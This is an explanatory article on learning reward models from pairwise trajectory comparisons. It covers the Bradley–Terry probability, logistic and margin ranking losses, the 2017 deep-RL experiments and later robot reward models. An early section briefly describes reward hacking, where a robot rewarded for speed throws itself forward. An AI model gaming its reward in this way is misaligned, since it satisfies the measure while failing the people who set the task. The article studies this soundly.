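# Learning human preferences from pairwise comparisons of trajectories

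## What is learned when people compare trajectories?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings and says which is better. A program fits a numerical score to many such answers, so that the recording the person preferred in each pair tends to get the higher score. The machine then practises until its own behaviour scores well. Researchers developed the approach for robots and video games, where good behaviour is often hard to define in a formula. It later became a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

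### A walking robot and two clips

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. The agent is the program that controls it. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the angles of the robot's joints, and sends back an action, such as a force for each motor. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable values called parameters. Training the agent means changing those values. A trajectory is the agent's sequence of observations and actions, for example from when the robot starts until it falls over. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, which a person usually sees as a video clip.

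In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also supplies a reward after each step, a number that measures how good that step was. The return is the sum of the rewards over a segment or a trajectory, and the agent's task is to maximize it. For example, two clips of a robot might each last three steps, with the robot striding forward in clip A and shuffling in clip B.

| Clip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
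|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The labeller, the person (or sometimes the program) comparing the clips, says only that A is better than B and supplies none of these numbers. The rewards come from the reward model, a second neural network that takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. Training only pushes the total for A above the total for B, so the second step of A doesn't have to be worth 0.8. Rewards of 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would fit this comparison equally well, because they also add up to 2.0. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024), a survey of the field, lists tracing a preference between trajectories back to the states and actions that mattered as a general difficulty. Other comparisons narrow the possible rewards, since similar steps appear in other clips with different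 steps around them.

The score difference, Δ, is the first item's score minus the second's, here 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The sigmoid function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any score difference into a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1.0) is about 0.73 and σ(−1.0) is about 0.27. With the rewards in the table, the model therefore predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73 times in 100. A loss function measures how badly such predictions fit the labellers' actual answers, so a lower loss is better. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, so a training program can reduce the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small distance against the gradient.

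### Why ask for comparisons?

The obvious alternative to learning from comparisons is to write the reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the aim often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what its designers wanted. This is usually called reward hacking. For instance, a walking robot rewarded for forward speed might learn to throw itself forward.

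Someone who cannot write a reward function may still be able to demonstrate the task, and inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from demonstrations. However, people have no natural way to steer a body with many joints and a non-human shape. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, pointed out that an expert who cannot demonstrate a behaviour may still recognise it when it is done well, and say which of two attempts comes closer to it. Demonstration is even harder for swarms of small robots, the case that motivated *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011). The expert can hardly take the place of one robot, and usually does not know what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed.

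In theory, scores should be more informative than comparisons. A rating from 0 to 100 can hold far more information than a choice between two clips, which is a single bit, and anyone who has the ratings can work out the comparisons from them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this reasoning holds for people. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to compare pairs. The tasks included judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities.

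Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons. In all seven tasks, the converted answers contained more errors than the direct comparisons. (Two tasks had no correct answers, so for these they counted disagreements between workers.) The gap was small for ratings of advertising taglines, 31 per cent against 29, and large for distances, 46 per cent against 17. Comparing was also faster in every task. The median worker spent 144 seconds comparing paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes and 525 seconds counting the mistakes. Their explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. Scores are also hard to calibrate, since some people rate generously and others harshly, and one person's habits can drift.

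None of those items was a trajectory, but experience with trajectories and text supports the same conclusion. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially for simulated robots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people rating text with numbers struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues also removed human error by having a program report each segment's true total reward, which the reward model learned to predict. Comparisons still worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

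However, a plain comparison doesn't record the strength of a preference, so a labeller who finds A slightly better than B gives the same answer as one who finds it vastly better. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of the standard method, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites work in which graded comparisons outperformed plain ones. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that the error of the final estimates depends on the number of items and answers in the same way for comparisons and scores, so comparisons give better estimates only where they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They advise trying both on a few items with known values before choosing.

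### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues gave labellers four possible answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, "tie", and "can't tell". A tie meant that the clips looked about equally good. "Can't tell" was for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, labellers were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen down and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. The program kept ties as data and discarded "can't tell" answers. Labellers were to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, not how the agent had got into its situation.

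For the walking robot, training starts from a policy with random parameters, so the first clips show little more than twitching and falling. A program cuts segments out of these trajectories and chooses which pairs to show. This choice matters because every answer takes human time, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes as a critical bottleneck. One common approach is to train several reward models and pick the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues did this, but in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing at random.

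A person then answers, which took three to five seconds on average in the 2017 work, with clips of one to two seconds. The program refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and the agent trains to raise its return under the refitted model. The robot begins to move differently, which supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats. These stages can all run at the same time, as they did in the system of Christiano and colleagues. Because the reward model is refitted repeatedly, the agent's target keeps changing. Clip A may have a return of 2.0 today and 1.6 after the next refit, even though the clip is the same.

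The reward model makes this practical. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch and score. In the 2017 experiments, labellers gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

Collecting all the answers at the start would be cheaper still, but a reward model is only dependable for behaviour similar to what its clips contained, and an agent soon moves beyond that behaviour as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected answers only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Results for text are mixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that when the task was summarising online posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continued data collection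 71 per cent of the time over the one trained without it. For simpler tasks of writing in a certain style, continued collection made almost no difference. Many studies do work offline, with a fixed set of answers.

Many experiments replace people with a scripted labeller, a program that answers comparisons using a known reward function. Given the two clips above and the rewards in the table, it would calculate totals of 2.0 and 1.0 and answer "A" every time. This makes experiments cheap and lets researchers measure the agent's performance on the true reward. It also removes human error, unless researchers deliberately simulate it.

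### From handwriting samples to language models

In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to use paired comparisons to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. An observer who sees the same pair on different occasions gives different answers. Thurstone therefore treated the impression each sample makes as fluctuating around a typical value, and used the proportion of answers in each direction to work out how far apart the typical values are. In the simplest version, a sample that wins 76 per cent of its comparisons with another is one unit above it, where a unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and the observer is not allowed to answer "equal". The sigmoid relates how often A wins to how far A is ahead in the same way, but with a slightly different curve.

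*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) took a first step towards bringing comparisons into reinforcement learning. In a paper from the same conference volume, Akrour and colleagues describe a procedure in which a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. A ranking support vector machine fits a linear score to the rankings, and the robot uses that score to search for its next policy. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a better rule for choosing what to show the expert. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, a car that has to climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

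These experts ranked whole demonstrations. Wilson and colleagues asked their expert to compare only two short trajectories from the same starting state, ten steps long in most of their tests, but this expert was a program that knew the target policy. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined deep neural networks, short clips that could start from different states, and paid human labellers. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, with less than ten times the human effort.

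Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. Their labellers read four continuations of the same passage, all written by the language model GPT-2, and picked the best. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with text, the user's prompt takes the place of the starting state and the entire response counts as a single action. In the standard form, that action does not determine the next state, because the next prompt comes from a dataset. The reward model therefore gives the whole response one score instead of adding up step rewards. If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is still 1.0 and the predicted probability still 0.73, so a loss function devised for text can also train a reward model for robots. But this form of the text setting has no return to divide among the steps of a clip, so an experiment on text alone cannot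 show how a loss function affects that division.

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the method famous. According to Lambert, training on preferences is now one of several stages after a language model's initial training. Others include imitating good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The labeller is often another language model. Academic studies find that these labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

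## How do comparisons become a reward model?

### From step rewards to a probability

A reward model outputs a number for every step, whereas a labeller gives one answer about two whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards in each clip. For the two walking clips, the totals are R(A) = 2.0 and R(B) = 1.0, as before. They then assumed that each clip has a weight that grows exponentially with its total, and that the labeller chooses a clip with a probability equal to its share of the combined weight:

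P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The exponential makes every weight positive, even when a total is negative. In the example the weights are 7.39 and 2.72, so A's share is 0.731. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R(A)) leaves 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = R(A) − R(B). This is the sigmoid σ(Δ), and σ(1.0) is again 0.731.

This rule is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the 1920s to rate tournament players. Elo ratings in chess follow the same curve on a different scale, on which a Δ of 1.0 is about 174 points. Differences add up under the model. If A leads B by 1.0 and B leads a third clip C by 1.0, then A leads C by 2.0 and should win 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

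This convenience depends on an assumption, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states for generated images: a preference depends only on the quality of each item, and not on any interaction between the two. Adding up the rewards involves another assumption. Christiano and colleagues gave early and late steps equal weight, as if the labeller did not care when in the clip something good happened. (Whether people judge by summed reward at all is doubtful, as a later section explains.)

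### The loss and its gradient

The next task is to find parameters for the reward model that make the labellers' actual answers as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. If the answers are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. With the preferred clip first in Δ, each answer then adds this amount to the loss:

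loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

This is the logistic loss. Many papers call it the cross-entropy loss, a more general name that also covers labels split between the two answers. Christiano and colleagues recorded ties this way.

In the example, the labeller prefers A, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller had chosen B, whether deliberately or by mistake, the model would have given the recorded answer a probability of 0.269, and the loss would have been 1.313. The two losses differ by exactly 1.0, which is the score difference. The gap equals the score difference for any pair, so a reversed label raises the loss more when the model is more confident.

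The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 1. Its size is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller did not choose, and it determines how strongly one comparison pushes the two totals apart.

| Δ (preferred clip first) | Predicted probability of the answer | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
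| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Suppose the training program could change the six step rewards in the example directly, and moved each by a tenth of its gradient. Each reward in A would rise by 0.027 and each reward in B would fall by 0.027, so Δ would grow from 1.0 to about 1.16. If the label were reversed, each reward would move the other way by 0.073. All the rewards in a clip change by the same amount because they are added with equal weight.

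Training changes the network's parameters, which all the steps share. The gradient for one comparison is therefore the push multiplied by the difference between two sums, one measuring how the parameters affect the rewards in A and the other how they affect the rewards in B. A pair changes the model more when the prediction was more wrong and when the clips differ more in the features the network uses. If the clips are nearly identical, the two sums almost cancel.

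Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) use the logistic loss in *Rewarding DINO* partly because it concentrates training on pairs that are ambiguous or in the wrong order. Their model scores camera images from 24 simulated robot manipulation tasks, and their labels come from known reward functions, not people. They divide Δ by a "temperature" inside the loss. A lower temperature penalises misordered pairs more heavily and makes the penalty fade faster once the order is right.

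The loss never reaches zero, however large Δ becomes. If A beats B in every comparison, the best fit is an infinite lead for A, so the data alone can't stop the rewards from growing. To limit this growth, Christiano and colleagues penalized large parameter values. They held out about 37 per cent of the comparisons from training and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on those comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

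When labellers disagree about a pair, the score difference that best fits their answers is finite. If they choose A over B in 73.1 per cent of many comparisons, the average loss is lowest where σ(Δ) equals 0.731, which is at Δ = 1.0. The size of the score difference therefore depends on how often labellers choose each trajectory. Real datasets seldom contain the same pair many times, so the network has to pool the answers to similar pairs.

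### What comparisons leave open

If every step's reward goes up by 5, the total for each three-step clip goes up by 15, and Δ stays the same. Comparing clips of equal length therefore can't reveal such a constant, but comparing clips of different lengths can, because a five-step clip would gain 25 and a three-step clip only 15.

The constant matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, adding a positive constant to each step's reward encourages staying upright, and subtracting a constant can make an early fall the best option. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all episodes the same length, mainly because ending an episode at a fall reveals part of the task. They also shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*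 (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) fixes the constant in its theoretical analysis by requiring the reward function's parameters to sum to zero. For text, each prompt can have its own constant if labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 on one prompt need not mean the same as 2.0 on another.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the rewards open. Labellers differ in how reliably they pick the better clip, and the rationality coefficient β expresses this as a factor on the score difference:

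P(A beats B) = σ(βΔ)

At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and as β grows the labeller's error rate approaches zero. But we can estimate only the product of β and the score difference Δ from the data. For example, a fairly careless labeller (β = 1) with a score difference of 1.0 has the same answer probabilities as a careful one (β = 4) with a difference of 0.25. The usual solution is to set β to 1 and fit the scale of the rewards to the data. Krack and colleagues use a temperature, which equals 1/β.

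Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect training, because settings such as the learning rate work best with rewards of a certain size. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari games, and noted that adjusting the training settings would have worked equally well.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons can determine the reward of every step that can occur, including its additive constant and scale. This holds if β is known, the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the comparisons cover fragments of every length, including a single step compared with an empty fragment.

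If the labeller sees only whole trajectories from the start, different reward functions can still produce the same comparisons. One can assign a number Φ to each state, subtract it from the reward for leaving that state, and add its discounted value to the reward for arriving there. These changes cancel along a trajectory except at the start, so if Φ is the same for all starting states, every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. This operation, called potential shaping, moves reward between steps without changing which policies are best.

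In this analysis, a labeller who never makes mistakes is less informative, because such answers reveal only the order of the clips, whereas the error rate of a Bradley–Terry labeller also shows how far apart they are. That distance can matter when outcomes involve chance. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 6 and 10. A policy that always produces the middle one is better than one that produces the best and the worst equally often, since the latter averages 5. With returns of 0, 4 and 10, the order is the same but the gamble is better. Skalse and colleagues note that the advantage of noisy answers depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which is unlikely to hold perfectly in real data. In experiments with scripted labellers that always choose the higher return, the answers contain no information about scale, so the size of the learned rewards depends largely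 on penalties like the one described above and on when training stops.

### Dividing credit within a clip

One comparison pushes the predicted reward of every step in a clip equally, so the model can only learn which steps mattered from other pairs. Suppose each walking clip consists of a push-off, a swing and a landing. If two clips have the same push-off and landing, Δ is the difference between the predicted rewards for their swings, and the answer only gives information about the swing. Many overlapping comparisons act like simultaneous equations. But if good push-offs and good landings always appear together, the comparisons can't separate their effects, and the model may give all the credit to either one.

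Zhu and colleagues derive an error guarantee for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. But the guarantee covers error only in directions in which the compared items differed, so if a feature never differed within a pair, the comparisons don't constrain its weight.

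They also show that a good fit does not guarantee a good policy. They construct cases in which an agent that takes the action with the highest learned reward does badly on average, however many comparisons there are, because an action that is rare in the data can get a high estimate by luck. A "pessimistic" version, which lowers the estimated rewards of actions that are rare in the data, avoids this.

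Two recent methods for robots change how steps receive credit. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and uses expert behaviour to decide which steps get more weight. Each answer then changes the reward estimates for important steps more. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from training the model on segments and then relying on its estimates for single steps, even though the labels apply only to whole segments. Their method updates the policy with estimates for whole segments instead. It consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

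### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the standard method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds. For the robots, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari, the model took in four consecutive frames, with the score blacked out so that it could not read it.

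"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs people would compare next. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict which member of each pair a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

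For example, the three models might give clip A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in another. The average is the same, but the predictions for the first pair conflict, and an answer can help resolve the conflict. For the second pair, all three models rate the clips as close, so an answer would probably change them little. Christiano and colleagues considered choosing pairs by how much the predictions differ a crude substitute for calculating how useful each answer would be. In some tasks this method did worse than random choice, possibly because predictions also differ for odd clips that have little to do with doing the task well.

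On the robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after about 700 comparisons. With 1,400 answers from a scripted labeller, it did slightly better than with the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from, since it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful on most tasks. But on a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

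Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned substantially in most games, but results varied:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted answers matched or came close to training on the true reward.
- In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, agents improved a lot but never matched it.
- In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
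- In the driving game Enduro, human answers beat the true reward under the same kind of training algorithm. Random exploration seldom gets the agent past another car, but people gave credit for getting closer to one.

In the Atari games, training with human labels often worked about as well as training with 40 per cent fewer scripted labels. These comparisons are not very precise, because each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others are averages over three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers did the labelling.

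Robots also learned behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made all of these comparisons themselves.

Christiano and colleagues used scripted answers in their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. Replacing the robot clips with single frames considerably reduced performance, and making up for it would have taken many more comparisons. The model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, while beyond a certain length the time they took rose in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this proportional relationship held.

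The final system included the assumption that labellers answer at random 10 per cent of the time (see the section on wrong labels). The researchers estimated that the roughly 5,000 answers for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### What has changed since

The formula is still in use. *PrefO2O* (2026) describes preference-based reinforcement learning with the same summed rewards, the same Bradley–Terry probability and the same cross-entropy loss. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also starts from this formula, applying it to robots that learn from human comparisons.

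*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot behaviour, observes that pairwise comparison has remained while the judge has shifted from people towards learned or simulated substitutes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives examples in which a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, compares or ranks the images. The network that learns from the comparisons is often a vision-language model too, which has made it practical to drop the assumption that each clip is scored separately.

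*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compare videos of robot manipulation. The model takes a written instruction and two videos, and outputs one number for the pair. This number replaces Δ, the difference between the two videos' scores, in the usual loss. The network can relate any frame of one video to any frame of the other, whereas a Bradley–Terry model processes each video separately and the training program compares them only by subtracting their scores.

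Liang and colleagues built the comparisons for this model automatically, without human labels, from a collection of more than a million trajectories covering 21 kinds of robot. They paired successful attempts with failed ones, and videos of the requested task with videos of another task. They also played parts of successful videos backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. Both videos in a pair had eight frames, so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality.

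They then compared joint viewing with a version trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. The test videos came from scenes not in the training data and showed failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same tasks. Kendall's τ measures how well the model's ranking agrees with the correct one, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.325 with Bradley–Terry and 0.655 with joint viewing (the paper's table has 0.643). If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66 to about 83 per cent.

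The τ values are based on the model's scores for single videos, not its comparisons of pairs. The model also estimates after every frame how much of the task is complete, and the ranking uses the last estimate. Training the model on two videos together therefore improved its later scoring of single videos. Liang and colleagues think this is because the network can compare the videos directly, while separate scores are more sensitive to calibration between batches of training data.

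The result strongly supports their design but is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry in general. Training on completion estimates without comparisons gave a τ of about 0.3, so the Bradley–Terry loss added almost nothing in this experiment. That is surprising given how well the loss has worked elsewhere, and it may mean that the loss suited this particular network badly. Automatic labels also tend to involve obvious differences, such as success versus failure, and people's answers about two similar clips could give a different result.

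### Why a separate score is still needed

A model that can only compare trajectories is awkward to use for training an agent. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for the trajectory the agent has just produced, usually at every step, and there may be nothing to compare it with. One could compare the agent's attempts with each other, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that, in image generation, scoring G candidates separately takes G evaluations, while comparing all pairs takes G(G − 1)/2. For 16 candidates, that is 16 evaluations for separate scoring and 120 for pairwise comparison.

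The 120 becomes 240 if the model sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because such models can favour an item because of its position. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) combines the verdicts from both orders when a model compares two robot videos, and also has the model analyse the second video before the first. Separate scores cannot have this bias, because swapping the clips only changes the sign of Δ, and σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) always add up to 1. Separate scores can also be used to discard every trajectory below some threshold, a use that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* mentions for images.

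The Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs but scores items one at a time, which is an unusual advantage. *PaTaRM* (2025), a paper about text, describes this combination and tries to reproduce it in models that write out their judgements.

Liang and colleagues instead trained one network to do both jobs. The network reads its input in order and estimates completion after each frame of the first video, before it sees the second. The estimates therefore work just as well without a second video. In a test with a real robot arm, they served as the reward for an agent that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The agent's success rate rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent under the best competing reward model.

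The completion estimates also have a fixed zero and scale, which comparisons alone do not provide. In a successful demonstration with eight frames, the target is 1/8 after the first frame and 1 after the last. Such targets are easy to produce for successes, but there is no obvious target when a robot picks up a marker, carries it halfway and drops it. For failed attempts like this, most of the training signal comes from the comparisons.

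## What does a margin ranking loss do?

The logistic loss keeps falling, however far the preferred clip is ahead. A margin ranking loss stops at a chosen lead, the margin m:

loss = max(0, m − Δ)

As before, Δ is the preferred clip's score minus the other clip's. The loss is zero if Δ is at least the margin m, and m − Δ otherwise.

### A slope and a floor

As Δ increases, the margin ranking loss falls in a straight line to zero at Δ = m and stays there. The two straight parts of its graph meet at a corner, like an open hinge, so many papers call it the hinge loss. The logistic loss also falls in an almost straight line at first, but then flattens gradually and never reaches zero.

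The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −1 when Δ is below m and 0 when Δ is above it. At Δ = m the gradient is undefined, and programs assign it a value. The two walking clips have totals of 2.0 and 1.0, so Δ is 1.0 if the labeller prefers A and −1.0 if the label is reversed.

| Loss | Labeller prefers A | Label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ranking, m = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Margin ranking, m = 2 | 1 | 3 |
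| Logistic | 0.313 | 1.313 |

With m = 1, clip A's lead has just reached the margin, so there is nothing to correct. With m = 2, the order is right, but the lead is 1.0 too small. Suppose the training program again moves each of the six step rewards by a tenth of its gradient. With m = 2, each reward in A rises by 0.1 and each reward in B falls by 0.1, so Δ goes from 1.0 to 1.6, compared with 1.16 under the logistic loss. A second update raises Δ to 2.2, which exceeds the margin, so the pair has no further effect on training.

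The hinge loss has the same gradient with respect to the score difference whether a pair narrowly misses the margin or is badly misordered, while the logistic loss has a gradient that grows with the size of the error.

The margin also rules out the useless solution of giving every clip the same score, which would have a loss of zero on every pair if m were 0.

### From search results to trajectories

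*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard form of this loss to *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002), which aimed to improve a search engine by using records of which results people clicked. Suppose someone clicks on the first, third and seventh links in a list. If they read from the top, they saw the second link and passed over it, so the third is probably better than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. People click on the most promising of the links they see, so a click doesn't show that a page is good in itself. The data therefore consist of pairs with a preferred member, like comparisons of clips.

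Joachims gave each page a score that was a weighted sum of features, such as the number of words it shared with the query. Ideally, the weights would put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. Counting such pairs is known as the 0–1 loss, since each pair adds 1 if it is misordered and 0 if it is not. Finding the weights that minimise this count is NP-hard, so there is no known method that is efficient in general. The ranking support vector machine solves an easier problem. It chooses the weights w and an amount of slack ξ for each pair so as to minimise

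½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all the slacks)

under the condition that every pair has Δ ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ never negative. Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C is a number that the user sets.

Slack is the amount by which a pair's lead, Δ, may fall short of 1. The objective penalizes slack, so the best choice for each pair is the smallest amount allowed, max(0, 1 − Δ), which is the margin ranking loss with m = 1. A misordered pair needs a slack of more than 1, so the number of misordered pairs can't exceed the total slack, and reducing the total slack limits that number. The problem is also convex, so any locally best solution is the best overall.

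Without slack, a single pair of contradictory labels would leave the problem with no solution. The penalty on the weights is needed because doubling all the weights doubles every lead, so any positive lead could otherwise be scaled up to 1. If each item is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the distance between two items along the direction of w is Δ/‖w‖. When every pair leads by at least 1, the closest pair is therefore at least 1/‖w‖ apart. The penalty favors small weights, so among all the weightings that order the pairs correctly, it selects the one with the widest gap between the closest pair.

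Suppose a robot's score depends on one feature, the share of time it spends upright. That share is 0.8 in the preferred trajectory and 0.6 in the other. A weight of 5 gives a lead of 1 and an objective of ½ × 25 = 12.5. If C is 100, this is the best solution. If C is 10, a weight of 2 is better, because the objective falls to 2 + 6 = 8 even though the lead is 0.4 and the slack is 0.6. Lowering C allows more shortfalls in return for smaller weights.

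In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues used the same optimisation problem, with a margin of 1, for whole trajectories. Their program sorted the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. The ranking support vector machine then learned one weight per cluster, with C set to 100.

The program also used the margin to choose which trajectory to show the expert next. For each candidate trajectory, it solved the problem twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate to the best trajectory so far and once as if the expert had not. If one of the expert's possible answers required larger weights, and so left a narrower margin, the program treated that answer as less likely.

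The experts in these tests were scripted. In the hill-climbing task they preferred the car that reached the top soonest, and in the simulated cancer treatment they preferred the patient with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. In both tasks APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of starting from an expert's demonstration. These results show that a hinge loss can work on small problems with reliable answers, but they don't show whether another loss would have done better.

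The hinge was the most common loss among the early papers listed in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Survey* (Wirth et al., 2017) whose scores are weighted sums of features. Researchers switched to the logistic loss when they began using deep networks. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues as the first to use a deep network for the score.

### Why the scale needs a limit

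Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, but the smallest gap between the preferred trajectory's score and the other's is only 0.01. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises that gap to 1, and multiplying them by 10,000 raises it to 100, without changing the best policy. So unless the size of the scores is limited, a model that can meet one margin m can meet any other, and the choice of m makes no real difference.

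For a weighted sum of features, we can work out exactly how the limit and the margin interact. With a general margin m, the quantity to minimise is

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of max(0, m − Δ))

Now write the weights as w = m × v. Every Δ is then m times the score difference under v, and the whole expression becomes

m² × [½‖v‖² + (C/m) × (sum of max(0, 1 − Δ under v))]

The factor m² at the front doesn't affect which v is best. A margin of 2 with C = 100 therefore gives the same ranking as a margin of 1 with C = 50, but with scores twice as large. Only the ratio of C to the margin affects the ranking, so the margin can be fixed at 1 without ruling out any rankings.

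In deep networks, the limit can come from several sources, including weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update and acts as the norm penalty. This limit is looser than in the linear case because the layers multiply each other's effects. In a typical network with three layers of weights, making every weight 26 per cent larger roughly doubles the output.

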